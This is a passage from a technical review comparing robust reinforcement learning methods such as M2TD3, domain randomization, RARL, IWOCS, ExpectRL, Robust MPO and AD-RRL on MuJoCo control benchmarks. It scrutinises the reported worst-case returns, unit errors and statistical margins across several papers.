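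A policy can also still fail after a large relative gain. On Hopper 3, M2TD3 doubles TD3's worst-case return, from 140 to 284, but TD3's return in the nominal Hopper is about 3,010. The best achievable worst-case return on these tasks is unknown, so the scores rank the methods but don't show how close any of them is to the max-min solution.

M2TD3 has a higher mean than DR on 13 of the 17 tasks. On seven of those 13 (all three Ant tasks, both pendulum tasks, HalfCheetah 2 and Hopper 2), the difference is more than twice its standard error. DR has the higher mean on the other four tasks, but never by more than one standard error. M2TD3 therefore looks better overall, though on about half of the tasks ten training runs are too few to tell which method is better. SoftM2TD3, the variant that averages over its candidate environments, has a higher mean than DR on 15 tasks.

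### Why RARL and M3DDPG fall below nominal training

Training across the uncertainty set isn't enough to ensure a gain in worst-case return. RARL and M3DDPG also train this way, but on 14 of the 17 tasks RARL's worst-case return is lower than that of TD3 trained only on the nominal environment, and M3DDPG's is lower on nine.

One possible reason is that M3DDPG and RARL both use DDPG, TD3's weaker predecessor. Tanabe and colleagues found it difficult to replace DDPG with TD3 in M3DDPG, and they built RARL on DDPG as well. M2-DDPG, which is M2TD3 built on DDPG, shows how much the base algorithm matters. It scores lower than M2TD3 on 16 tasks, including Walker 2, where it scores 850 instead of 3,140. It also scores lower than plain DR on ten tasks, because DR uses TD3. On these benchmarks, a better base algorithm can improve scores more than a better robust objective.

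But DDPG can't be the whole explanation. M2-DDPG beats nominal-only TD3 on 12 tasks, RARL on all 17 and M3DDPG on 15. M2-DDPG, RARL and M3DDPG share a base algorithm and can all sample the whole set, so most of the difference between them must come from how they use the data. This fits the known problems with RARL's alternating updates and M3DDPG's overly strong adversary.

Tanabe and colleagues also ran RARL with TRPO, the algorithm in the original RARL paper, and on ten tasks it scored below TD3 trained only in the nominal environment. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because TRPO discards old data and often needs more steps than TD3. A fairer baseline for RARL would be DDPG trained only in the nominal environment. Without that baseline, the table shows that RARL scored below a stronger, nominally trained algorithm, but not that training across the set made DDPG worse.

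### The three-parameter tasks in *RRLS*

The *RRLS* benchmark removes this problem. Zouitine and colleagues built all five methods on TD3, with the same network sizes and 5 million training steps. They tested the methods on the three-parameter version of every robot except the pendulum, with ten training seeds and five episodes per environment.

They report normalized scores. If $v$ is a method's worst-case return on a task, its normalized score is

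$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|}.$$

TD3 therefore always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it beats TD3. On Ant, the worst-case return is 20 for DR, −124 for TD3 and 2,323 for M2TD3. DR's normalized score is $(20+124)/(2323+124)=144/2447\approx0.06$, so DR achieved about 6% of M2TD3's improvement over TD3.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Average |
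|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DR | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.04 | −0.58 |

With TD3 underneath, RARL beats nominal-only training on all five robots. In the table, it beats DR only on Ant and HumanoidStandup. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round, with HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker as the exceptions where RARL does better.)

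NR-MDP is the only method here that aims for robustness without changing the masses or friction, and it does worse than TD3 on every robot. That is evidence against this version of NR-MDP, though the method is very sensitive to its settings.

The averages in the last column include HumanoidStandup, where the normalized scores are unreliable. M2TD3 leads TD3 there by about 7,300, but the standard deviation of returns across training runs is about 24,300 for M2TD3 and 16,600 for TD3. The lead is smaller than its standard error. The normalization divides every method's score by this uncertain lead, which inflates both the differences between methods and the noise. DR's normalized standard deviation on this task is 4.1, more than four times the distance between TD3 and M2TD3.

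Without HumanoidStandup, NR-MDP's average rises from −0.58 to −0.18 and DR's from 0.52 to 0.64, while RARL's falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. So most of NR-MDP's apparent failure comes from the one robot where the unit of measurement is almost meaningless. Zouitine and colleagues say the variance in many environments prevents statistical conclusions.

In the raw scores, M2TD3 beats nominal-only TD3 by more than four standard errors on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. DR beats it by more than three on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but has no clear lead on Ant. M2TD3 and DR differ clearly only on Ant. The gap between them is a little under two standard errors on Walker and less than one on the other three robots. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah stays so well balanced when its mass or friction changes that a conservative value function helps little.

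### The same tasks in two papers

Both papers tested TD3, DR and M2TD3 on the same three-parameter sets. The 2022 columns in this table show the worst-case returns from Tanabe and colleagues, and the 2024 columns show those from *RRLS*.

| Task | TD3, 2022 | TD3, 2024 | DR, 2022 | DR, 2024 | M2TD3, 2022 | M2TD3, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 3 | −99 | −124 | −320 | 20 | 100 | 2,323 |
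| HalfCheetah 3 | −610 | −546 | 1,090 | 2,211 | 930 | 2,032 |
| Hopper 3 | 140 | 69 | 210 | 245 | 284 | 274 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 57,000 | 64,577 | 54,100 | 64,887 | 62,000 | 71,901 |
| Walker 3 | 170 | 114 | 1,320 | 1,318 | 1,940 | 2,214 |

M2TD3's return on Ant 3 is about 23 times as high in the second paper. The difference is about ten times its standard error, so random seeds can't explain it. Zouitine and colleagues ran the official M2TD3 code with the same parameter ranges and number of training steps.

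One difference between the test protocols should have lowered the 2024 scores rather than raised them. Each 2024 average covered five episodes instead of 30, which made it noisier, and the lowest of 1,000 noisy averages tends to be too low.

On HalfCheetah, the scores of both DR and M2TD3 roughly doubled while TD3's hardly changed, so the cause is probably not specific to M2TD3. A different simulator version could explain the change, but neither paper establishes the cause.

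M2TD3 and DR rank the same way in both papers on each task. M2TD3 has the higher mean on four tasks, and DR has it on HalfCheetah. But the size of the gap differs. On Ant 3, M2TD3 leads DR by 420 in one paper and by about 2,300 in the other. If we apply the *RRLS* normalization to the 2022 scores, DR gets −1.1 on Ant 3 instead of 0.06.

RARL scores below nominal-only TD3 on four of these five tasks in the 2022 results, but above it on all five in the 2024 results. The two versions of RARL use different base algorithms, so the reversal isn't a failed replication. It does mean that a raw score from one paper is a poor baseline for a new method in another, even when the task has the same name.

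### IWOCS and a sequence of ordinary problems

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, proposed a full-set method without a learned adversary. They call it IWOCS, for "Incremental Worst-Case Search". It starts from the fact that, for rectangular uncertainty sets, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P).$$

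The right-hand side describes a search for the environment in which even the best policy does badly. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy for any one environment, so a series of ordinary training runs might solve the robust problem.

The equality can fail for a box of physical parameters. Suppose one gait earns 10 on slick floors and 0 on grippy ones, and another does the reverse. The right-hand side is 10 because each floor has a gait that earns 10, but no single gait earns 10 on both. Zouitine and colleagues note that the MuJoCo sets aren't rectangular, and they treat the method as a heuristic for those sets.

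IWOCS works as follows:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the environment in which the current policy has the lowest return.
3. Train an ordinary agent from scratch in that environment alone, using SAC.
4. Combine the agents trained so far. In each state, take the action of the agent whose critic predicts the lowest return, because that agent's environment is the most pessimistic guess about where the robot is.
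5. Repeat from step 2 until the search finds no environment worse than the critics predict, or the training budget runs out.

A critic's estimate is unreliable in states that its agent never visited. Each agent therefore has a model that predicts the next state in its own environment. IWOCS excludes an agent if its model's error on the last transition exceeded a threshold, and uses the default policy if it excludes every agent.

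On a small grid world with 25 possible wind strengths, IWOCS found the worst wind after two iterations and reached the same value as robust value iteration, which applies the robust Bellman equation repeatedly.

On MuJoCo, Zouitine and colleagues ran IWOCS on the 11 tasks with two or three uncertain parameters and took the other methods' scores from the 2022 paper. One version finds the worst environment with an evolutionary search, and the other, IWOCS\*, tries every point on a grid. IWOCS\* has a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 on eight of the 11 tasks, and the evolutionary version does on six. Some of the leads are very large. IWOCS\* scores 3,358 to M2TD3's 533 on Hopper 2, and a perfect 1,000 to M2TD3's 356 on InvertedPendulum 2. Both versions do worse than M2TD3 on Ant.

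The paper summarizes this as an average normalized score of 2.04 for IWOCS\*, but that number isn't reliable, because the paper's normalized scores only make sense if some of TD3's returns are off by a factor of ten. For example, the paper gives DR a score of 0.61 on Ant 3, which matches a TD3 return of −990. With the listed return of −99, the correct score is −1.1. The raw returns don't have this problem.

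The worst-case search also seems to account for less of the gain than a reader might infer from the headline numbers. For most tasks, the paper lists the default policy's worst-case return before any search, which we can compare with the final score of IWOCS\*.

| Task | M2TD3 | Default policy of IWOCS | IWOCS\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 500 | 2,270 |
| Ant 3 | 100 | −1,210 | −690 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 1,570 | 3,020 |
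| HalfCheetah 3 | 930 | 280 | 330 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 3,350 | 3,358 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 56,700 | 66,200 |
| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 3,770 | 4,100 |

On Hopper 2, the default policy already achieves essentially the whole score, and the search added nothing in any of the ten runs. On Walker 2, the default policy scores higher than M2TD3 before the search begins. The search clearly helps on Ant 2 and HalfCheetah 2, where it raises the worst-case return by about 1,800 and 1,450, respectively.

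The default policy was also trained with domain randomization (DR). On Hopper 2, it scored about seven times as much as the DR policy of Tanabe and colleagues (468) with less than half the training steps. The most likely reason is that it was built on SAC rather than TD3. SAC trained only in the nominal environment scored about 1,400 on Hopper 2 and 580 on Hopper 3, well above M2TD3's 533 and 284. But on Ant and HumanoidStandup, nominal-only SAC did worse than nominal-only TD3. On Hopper, at least, choosing between TD3 and SAC mattered more than choosing between M2TD3 and DR.

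IWOCS has a few other advantages in this comparison. Its policy has a short memory, because the check on the last transition provides some information about the friction and masses, while M2TD3's policy uses only the current state. Its training phases alone use all 4 or 5 million steps, so the search takes additional steps. The evolutionary version allows 600 test episodes for each of ten thresholds in every iteration, which could take more steps than all of the training.

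The ten runs also seem to share a single default policy, since its score is identical in all of them, so the small standard errors on tasks like Hopper 2 understate the uncertainty. The worst environments in the paper's tables come from a grid that stops one step short of the top of each range. For HalfCheetah, the highest friction on the grid is 3.61, although the range ends at 4.0, which Tanabe and colleagues had found to be one of the worst values on HalfCheetah 1.

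### Adversaries that change the parameters slowly

M2TD3 and RARL can also be combined with a limit on how fast the environment changes. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine and colleagues let the adversary change the parameters at every step, but by at most 0.001, with each parameter's range scaled to length 1. Moving a parameter across its full range therefore takes at least 1,000 steps, a whole episode.

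They applied this limit to RARL and to a simplified M2TD3, in which an adversary network replaces the five candidate environments. The resulting methods are TC-RARL and TC-M2TD3. In the stacked versions, the policy also receives the previous state and action, from which it could partly infer the parameters.

All methods went through two tests. The first used the usual grid with fixed parameters. In the second, a new adversary trained for 5 million steps against each finished policy and could change the parameters by up to 0.001 per step. The table shows normalized scores averaged over the five robots. The unit in each column is M2TD3's lead over TD3 in that test, which differs between the two.

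| Method | Fixed parameters | Slowly changing parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| DR | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TC-RARL | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 1.02 | 2.90 |
| Stacked TC-RARL | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| Stacked TC-M2TD3 | 0.58 | 2.10 |

In the fixed-parameter test, the scores and standard deviations of TD3, DR, M2TD3 and RARL match those in *RRLS* to the last digit. They evidently come from the same runs, so they don't count as a second replication of M2TD3's lead over DR.

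Slowing the adversary nearly triples RARL's score in the fixed-parameter test. Both versions can reach every environment in the set, so the improvement supports the view that an adversary with too much freedom makes policies overcautious. TC-M2TD3 is about level with M2TD3 on average, but the results differ greatly between robots. It beats M2TD3 on four of them, with scores from 1.19 to 1.49, but scores −0.06 on Ant, no better than nominal-only TD3.

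When the parameters change slowly, DR overtakes M2TD3, with a higher mean on every robot except HumanoidStandup, though the two are almost level on Walker. This may be because a slow adversary needs much of the episode to reach the worst environment, and DR's policy gets more reward in the milder environments before then. The ranking of these two full-set methods therefore depends on what the adversary is allowed to do in the test, but both beat nominal-only TD3 on average in either case.

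Zouitine and colleagues also trained a version of M2TD3 whose policy receives the true parameters as an input. The policy could ignore this input, so in principle it should never do worse than ordinary M2TD3. With fixed parameters, it scored 0.34 on HalfCheetah and 0.30 on Walker, compared with 1.00 for ordinary M2TD3. Scores on these benchmarks therefore depend on how well the training worked as much as on what information the policy had.

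## Does the gain come from the data or from the pessimism?

M2TD3 differs from nominal-only TD3 in both its data and its objective. To tell which change produces the higher scores, we need four agents: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. Clavier and colleagues report scores for four such agents on 15 of the MuJoCo tasks (all but the two pendulum tasks), with the expectile loss as the source of pessimism.

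### ExpectRL with domain randomization

The agent with both changes is ExpectRL trained with domain randomization (DR). Clavier and colleagues write its objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{U}(\Omega)}\big[v_\alpha^{\pi}(s_0,\omega)\big],$$

where $v_\alpha^{\pi}(s_0,\omega)$ is the policy's expectile value from the starting state $s_0$ in the environment with parameters $\omega$.

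As written, this objective is pessimistic within each environment and neutral between environments. But the critic in the algorithm doesn't receive $\omega$, so the expectile loss gives extra weight to the floors on which an action turned out badly. The algorithm is therefore more cautious about slick floors than its stated objective implies.

The best $\alpha$ varies by task. AutoExpectRL can't choose it under DR, because it evaluates an $\alpha$ by whether the return improved on the previous episode, and under DR the return also changes when the floor changes. Clavier and colleagues instead tried several values and reported the best one for each task.

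### Four agents on the same tasks

The table shows mean worst-case returns on six of the 15 tasks.

| Task | Nominal data, ordinary loss (TD3) | Nominal data, expectile loss (ExpectRL) | Full-set data, ordinary loss (DR) | Full-set data, expectile loss (DR + ExpectRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 1,590 | 2,490 | 1,640 | 2,720 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | −340 | −270 | 3,190 | 2,860 |
| Hopper 3 | 140 | 250 | 210 | 390 |
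| HumanoidStandup 3 | 57,000 | 71,000 | 54,000 | 84,000 |
| Walker 1 | 680 | 2,770 | 2,190 | 3,410 |
| Walker 3 | 170 | 650 | 1,320 | 1,140 |

HalfCheetah 1 has the largest data effect outside HumanoidStandup, whose returns are on a much larger scale. Pessimism alone leaves the worst-case return negative. Full-set data raises it by more than 3,000 with either loss, and adding pessimism to that data lowers it slightly. Clavier and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah needs exploration more than pessimism, and that it is stable enough not to need robustness. The second point is hard to reconcile with the scores, because full-set data made the agent much more robust without a pessimistic loss, raising its worst-case return from −340 to 3,190. DR may work especially well here because HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when the robot falls over, so every friction value contributes equally to the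 training data.

On Ant 2, by contrast, the gain comes mostly from the pessimism. Pessimism adds about 900 with nominal data and 1,080 with full-set data, while full-set data without pessimism adds almost nothing.

On Walker 1, pessimism alone quadruples the worst-case return, from 680 to 2,770, which is more than DR achieves. Better walking in the nominal environment can't explain much of this gain, because when Clavier and colleagues trained and tested ExpectRL and ordinary TD3 in that environment, ExpectRL led by only 9% on Walker. On Ant, ExpectRL led by 22% in the nominal environment and by 19% in the worst case on Ant 1, so its worst-case gain there may simply come from having learned to walk better.

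One possible reason for the Walker result is that pessimism steers the policy away from postures close to a fall, which would end the episode. But Hopper's episodes also end at a fall, and with nominal data pessimism adds only 40 to 110 to the worst-case return there.

### Counting the tasks

Clavier and colleagues list TD3's worst-case return on Ant 3 as −0.99 thousand, but it should be −99, because Tanabe and colleagues report the same figure in units of a hundred. The table below gives the counts as published, with the corrected count in brackets where it differs. The last column counts the tasks where the gain is more than twice its standard error, if we read the published error margins as standard errors.

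| Change | Tasks where the mean worst-case return rises | Gain above two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal to full-set data, ordinary loss | 13 of 15 (12) | 8 |
| Nominal to full-set data, expectile loss | 15 of 15 | 6 |
| Ordinary to expectile loss, nominal data | 15 of 15 (14) | 3 |
| Ordinary to expectile loss, full-set data | 10 of 15 | 3 |

The gains from data exceed the noise more often than the gains from pessimism do, although the two changes look about equally good in the first column. With the ordinary loss, the gains from data are clear on all three HalfCheetah tasks and all three Walker tasks. With the expectile loss, they are clear on all three HalfCheetah tasks but only one Walker task, mostly because the Walker scores with that loss vary so much between runs.

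ExpectRL trained only in the nominal environment has a higher mean than plain DR on six tasks: Ant 2, Hopper 3, Walker 1 and the three HumanoidStandup tasks. All six leads are smaller than 1.5 standard errors. DR leads by more than two standard errors on five of the other nine tasks. So if a designer could make only one of the two changes, training on the full uncertainty set would be safer than adding pessimism, though not on every robot.

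After the correction for Ant 3, pessimism may also have made the worst case there much worse. It lowered the score from −99 to −940 if ExpectRL's published score of −0.94 thousand is in the right units. But that score may have the same unit error, in which case ExpectRL and TD3 are about level.

Average returns depend even more on the data. Full-set data raises the average return on all 15 tasks with the ordinary loss and on 14 with the expectile loss. Pessimism raises it on 13 tasks with nominal data, but on only eight with full-set data. With full-set data, pessimism lowers the average on every Ant and HalfCheetah task, by 8% to 21%. On Hopper 3 it raises the average from 1,500 to 2,210, probably because that average includes many environments in which the DR policy falls.

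### Tuning and error margins

Clavier and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each task but gave the baselines no comparable tuning. This favors ExpectRL even if $\alpha$ makes no difference. If four settings are equally good and their measured scores are independent, the highest score will on average be about one standard error above its true value. On many of these tasks, this bias is as large as the apparent gain from pessimism.

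They also picked $\alpha$ separately for the worst-case and average returns. With DR, the two choices differed on seven of the 15 tasks, so the published worst-case and average scores for those tasks come from different policies. Lower values of $\alpha$ tended to give better worst-case returns, and higher values better average returns.

AutoExpectRL provides a partial check on the effect of tuning, because its bandit algorithm learns from returns in the nominal environment. Its worst-case return is also higher than TD3's on 14 tasks after the correction for Ant 3, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of pessimism with nominal data. On Walker 1 it scores 1,990, well below the tuned 2,770 but still about three times TD3's score. It beats plain DR on five tasks instead of six. One of its published scores, a worst-case return of 2,420 on Hopper 3, must be a misprint, because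 its average return on that task is 1,433. AutoExpectRL may still involve some tuning, because the researchers selected the best of its four outputs in the testing phase.

It is also unclear what the error margins measure. Those for the nominal results are labelled standard errors in the caption but standard deviations in the text. If the margins for ExpectRL on the robust tasks are standard deviations over ten runs, the standard errors are about a third as large, and more of the differences would be clear. With the expectile loss, the effect of the data would then exceed two standard errors on nine tasks instead of six.

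### Two codebases and two kinds of critic

Clavier and colleagues evidently reused the scores that Tanabe and colleagues published for TD3, DR and M2TD3, since the two sets match almost everywhere. Besides the discrepancy on Ant 3, M2TD3's score on Walker 3 is 1,340 in Clavier and colleagues' paper and 1,940 in Tanabe and colleagues' earlier one, and M2TD3's error margins on Hopper are ten times too large in the newer paper.

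This reuse matters much more for pessimism than for data. TD3 and DR share one codebase and the two versions of ExpectRL share another, so each data comparison stays within a single codebase, while each comparison of losses is between the two. They use different network sizes, and their critic learning rates differ by a factor of ten. On these benchmarks, rerunning a method can change its score a great deal, as happened with M2TD3 on Ant 3. Some of the apparent effect of pessimism could therefore come from the code.

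TD3 and DR here use the lower of two critics' estimates, which is already a form of pessimism, while ExpectRL has only one critic. Switching to ExpectRL therefore replaces one kind of pessimism with another. A cleaner baseline would be ExpectRL with $\alpha=0.5$ on both kinds of data.

Clavier and colleagues also tried an expectile of 0.5. For DR, they list the best settings as 2, 3 and 4, which presumably means 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If so, 0.5 never gave the best worst-case return on any of the 15 tasks. If all four values were equally good, the chance of that would be $0.75^{15}$, or about 1.3%. This is better evidence that a low expectile helps, because all the runs share the same code and have one critic. It doesn't show why a low expectile helps, since part of the benefit may come from reduced overestimation rather than from caution about bad floors.

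If the expectile mainly prepares the policy for bad environments, it should help more with full-set data, where the same action fails on some floors and succeeds on others. If it mainly improves the critic's estimates, it should help about as much with nominal data. Pessimism raises scores more with nominal data than with full-set data on nine of the 14 tasks other than Ant 3. This fits the second explanation slightly better, but with ten runs per method, comparisons between these gains are very noisy.

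### ExpectRL against M2TD3

On nominal data, ExpectRL has a lower worst-case return than M2TD3 on 12 of the 15 tasks. With domain randomization, its worst-case return is higher than M2TD3's on nine of the 15. The learning rule is the same in both cases, so the change in data alone put ExpectRL ahead on six tasks where it had been behind. This is the best support for Clavier and colleagues' claim that ExpectRL trailed M2TD3 because it lacked samples from dangerous environments.

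Clavier and colleagues call their method, DR with ExpectRL, competitive with M2TD3. That seems right, but the results don't show that it is better. Once M2TD3's error margins on Hopper are corrected, none of DR with ExpectRL's nine leads is larger than one and a half standard errors, while M2TD3's leads on Ant 2 and HalfCheetah 2 are both larger than two standard errors. The result is still interesting, because DR with ExpectRL doesn't track candidate environments or search for the worst one. It also has a higher average return than M2TD3 on every task but Hopper 1, with a lead of between 19% and 36% on HalfCheetah.

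### Robust MPO and its borrowed next states

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent that acts only in the nominal environment but learns from next states computed in perturbed ones.

They started from MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization), an actor-critic algorithm. At each update, MPO draws several actions from the current policy in each of a batch of stored states. It gives exponentially more weight to the actions that the critic values highly, and then fits the policy to the weighted actions. Robust MPO keeps this step and changes only the critic's target:

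1. The agent acts in the nominal environment and stores the state, action and reward.
2. Three versions of the simulator, with different physical parameters, each compute the next state $s'_i$ that follows from the stored state and action.
3. The critic evaluates each $s'_i$ with an action $a'_i$ drawn from the current policy, and the lowest value goes into the target:

$$r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,2,3\}}Q(s'_i,a'_i).$$

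In Cartpole Balance, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the three versions have poles of 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 meters. The agent runs episodes only with the shortest pole, which is the nominal one. The tests use poles of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 meters.

Robust MPO therefore falls between nominal-only and full-set training. It trains on the bad outcomes of single steps in perturbed environments, but it rarely acts in unfamiliar states because it always acts from a state that the nominal environment produced.

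Mankowitz and colleagues ran the main experiments on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs of 30,000 episodes each. All the agents' objectives included a term that discourages abrupt changes of policy. The robust agent did better than the ordinary one in the perturbed test environments on all nine tasks. In the Walker task, it learned to drag one leg, while the ordinary agent learned a regular gait.

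They also trained a "soft-robust" agent, which uses the average of the three next-state values instead of the minimum. This gives a useful sequence of agents:

| Agent | Environments it acts in | Next states in the target | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPO | nominal | nominal | only one |
| Soft-robust MPO | nominal | all three | average |
| Robust MPO | nominal | all three | minimum |
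| MPO with DR | all three | from the environment it is acting in | only one |

Soft-robust MPO adds perturbed data to ordinary MPO without adding pessimism, and it performed better on all nine tasks except Cheetah. Robust MPO adds pessimism without changing the source of the data, and the soft-robust agent did not outperform it. On a wider range of test environments, the soft-robust agent was ahead at first but fell behind as the perturbations grew. As in the 15-task comparison, perturbed data and pessimism each seem to contribute. No agent combined pessimism with purely nominal data, so these results can't show how much pessimism would help without the perturbed simulators.

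### More data for the ordinary agent

The robust agent trains on three next states for each one the ordinary agent gets, so it might do better simply because it has more data. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this on Cartpole Balance and Pendulum Swingup by training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes. It didn't improve, and sometimes it got worse, so more nominal data evidently can't replace varied data. They attribute the result to overfitting to the nominal environment.

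Next they trained the ordinary agent with DR on the same three environments as the robust agent. The robust agent still did significantly better on both tasks. On Pendulum Swingup they also ran DR with 100 environments, which improved its performance, but it still didn't outperform the robust agent, which used three.

Taken alone, these results suggest that the objective matters more than the data, but the test environments lay mostly outside the range of the three training environments. For Pendulum Swingup, the training values were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the test values were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. A policy optimized for the hardest training environment will probably do better in a slightly harder one than a policy optimized for average performance across all three. In the 15-task comparison, DR samples from the same box that the test covers, so it doesn't have to extrapolate.

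Two further experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues show that the choice of training environments matters. In one, they kept the robust objective but moved the third training value for Pendulum Swingup, and performance on the test values rose as the third value came closer to them. In the other, they lengthened the longest training pole in Cartpole Balance to 3.5 meters, far beyond the test lengths. The robust agent's performance fell but stayed well ahead of the ordinary agent's.

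The other experiment changed which of the three environments was nominal. With the 1.9-meter or 2.1-meter pole as the nominal one, the ordinary agent in Cartpole Balance did about as well as the robust one. It had failed earlier largely because it had trained with a pole a quarter as long as the test poles. On Pendulum Swingup, the middle value was still far from the test values, and the robust agent kept a significant lead.

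### Perturbed next states or perturbed episodes?

More surprisingly, Mankowitz and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that soft-robust MPO also significantly outperformed DR on both tasks. Neither agent takes a minimum over environments, so pessimism can't explain the difference.

Their explanation is that DR averages the errors from separate environments, while the soft-robust agent averages the values before it computes the error, which leads to different gradients. This can't be the whole story. Let $y_1,y_2,y_3$ be the three targets for the same state and action, and $\bar y$ their mean. Then

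$$\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(y_i-Q)^2=(\bar y-Q)^2+\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(y_i-\bar y)^2.$$

The left side is DR's loss if it has seen that state and action in all three environments, and the first term on the right is the soft-robust loss. The last term doesn't depend on $Q$, and the targets stay fixed during the update, so both losses have the same gradient and the difference must come from the data. The soft-robust agent gets all three outcomes for every stored state and action, whereas DR gets one, and the two agents also visit different states.

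On these two tasks, single perturbed steps from nominal states helped more than whole episodes in perturbed environments. This is only weak evidence against the idea that an agent must practice in the states to which a perturbed environment leads, because Cartpole and Pendulum are poor tests of it. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, and an agent learning to swing one up will pass through most combinations of the two whatever the pendulum's mass. Walker has many joints, so there are far more postures that an agent might not encounter in the nominal environment. Robust MPO improved on ordinary MPO in the Walker tasks, but Mankowitz and colleagues ran the DR comparison only on Cartpole and Pendulum.

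## Have nominal-only methods ever done better?

At least two nominal-only methods have beaten a full-set method in a published comparison. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) reports that its method, AD-RRL, was more robust than both M2TD3 and domain randomization (DR) on MuJoCo tasks. EWoK, which resamples next states from the nominal simulator, beat DR at balancing a pole. ExpectRL also had a higher mean than plain DR on a few of the robust MuJoCo tasks, though never by a clear margin.

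AD-RRL's result is the most serious challenge to full-set training, because it comes from simulated walking robots and the comparison includes M2TD3. But the full-set methods performed poorly even in the nominal environment, so the result is weak evidence about which training data is better.

### Conditional value at risk

AD-RRL aims to maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the return, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Suppose a policy earns 10 in 90% of its runs and 0 in the other 10%. Half of the worst 20% of runs then earn 0 and half earn 10, so the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 5.

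CVaR also has an adversarial form, which connects it to robustness. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory (the states, actions and rewards of one run) and $Z(\tau)$ its return. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\xi(\tau)Z(\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi(\tau)\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi(\tau)]=1.$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each trajectory by $\xi(\tau)$. In the example, it applies the largest factor allowed, 5, to the bad runs, which raises their total probability from 10% to 50%.

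This limit applies to the whole trajectory, whereas the balls and expectiles of other nominal-only methods limit each step separately. If Walker reaches an awkward posture only after ten unlikely slips in a row, a limit on each step can let the adversary make all ten slips certain. With $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR lets the adversary make that sequence at most ten times as likely.

### How AD-RRL generates bad trajectories

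Bad runs are rare, so an agent that relied on encountering them would waste most of its data. AD-RRL generates them with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from examples. The model produces a trajectory by starting from pure noise and refining it over $N$ denoising steps. It generates all the time steps together, which avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts each state from its own previous predictions.

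Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy in the nominal environment and stores the trajectories.
2. The diffusion model trains on the stored trajectories, and a second network learns to predict a trajectory's return, even when the trajectory is still partly noise.
3. The diffusion model generates new trajectories from stored starting states. At every denoising step, AD-RRL shifts the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return, and adjusts the actions to match the current policy.
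4. The policy trains on the generated trajectories with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

At denoising step $i$, an ordinary diffusion model draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. AD-RRL moves the mean to $\mu_i-c_i\Sigma_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the predicted return and

$$c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N\,g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i\,g_i}}.$$

If the variance is the same in every direction, the shift is $\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)/N}$ standard deviations, regardless of the gradient's size. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $N=50$ denoising steps, the shift is about 0.3 standard deviations.

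Foffano and colleagues chose this formula to keep $\xi$ below $1/\alpha$, but in their proof they check this limit only at the center of the shifted Gaussian. Further out, the ratio between the two Gaussians can exceed the limit. Each shift does add a relative entropy of only $\log(1/\alpha)/N$, so the generated trajectories stay within a relative-entropy ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$ around the model's ordinary ones. This guarantee is slightly weaker, because the ball contains every distribution that CVaR allows as well as some it doesn't.

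The generated trajectories are also only ten steps long, while a Hopper episode can last 1,000. The adversary's budget therefore resets every ten steps, and the policy never trains on states more than ten steps away from one that the nominal environment produced.

An exact CVaR adversary could only reweight trajectories that are possible in the nominal environment. The diffusion model's Gaussian noise, however, gives some probability to transitions that the nominal physics rules out, so steering could produce a transition resembling a slip on a slick floor, or one that no physics allows. This may help AD-RRL in a deterministic simulator, where exact pessimism about next states would have no effect.

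### AD-RRL against M2TD3 and DR

Foffano and colleagues trained AD-RRL for 1.5 million steps on each of five tasks: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker, InvertedPendulum and Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target). At test time, they changed one physical parameter at a time: mass and friction for the three walking robots; gravity for Hopper, HalfCheetah and InvertedPendulum; cart and pole mass for InvertedPendulum; and motor strength for Reacher.

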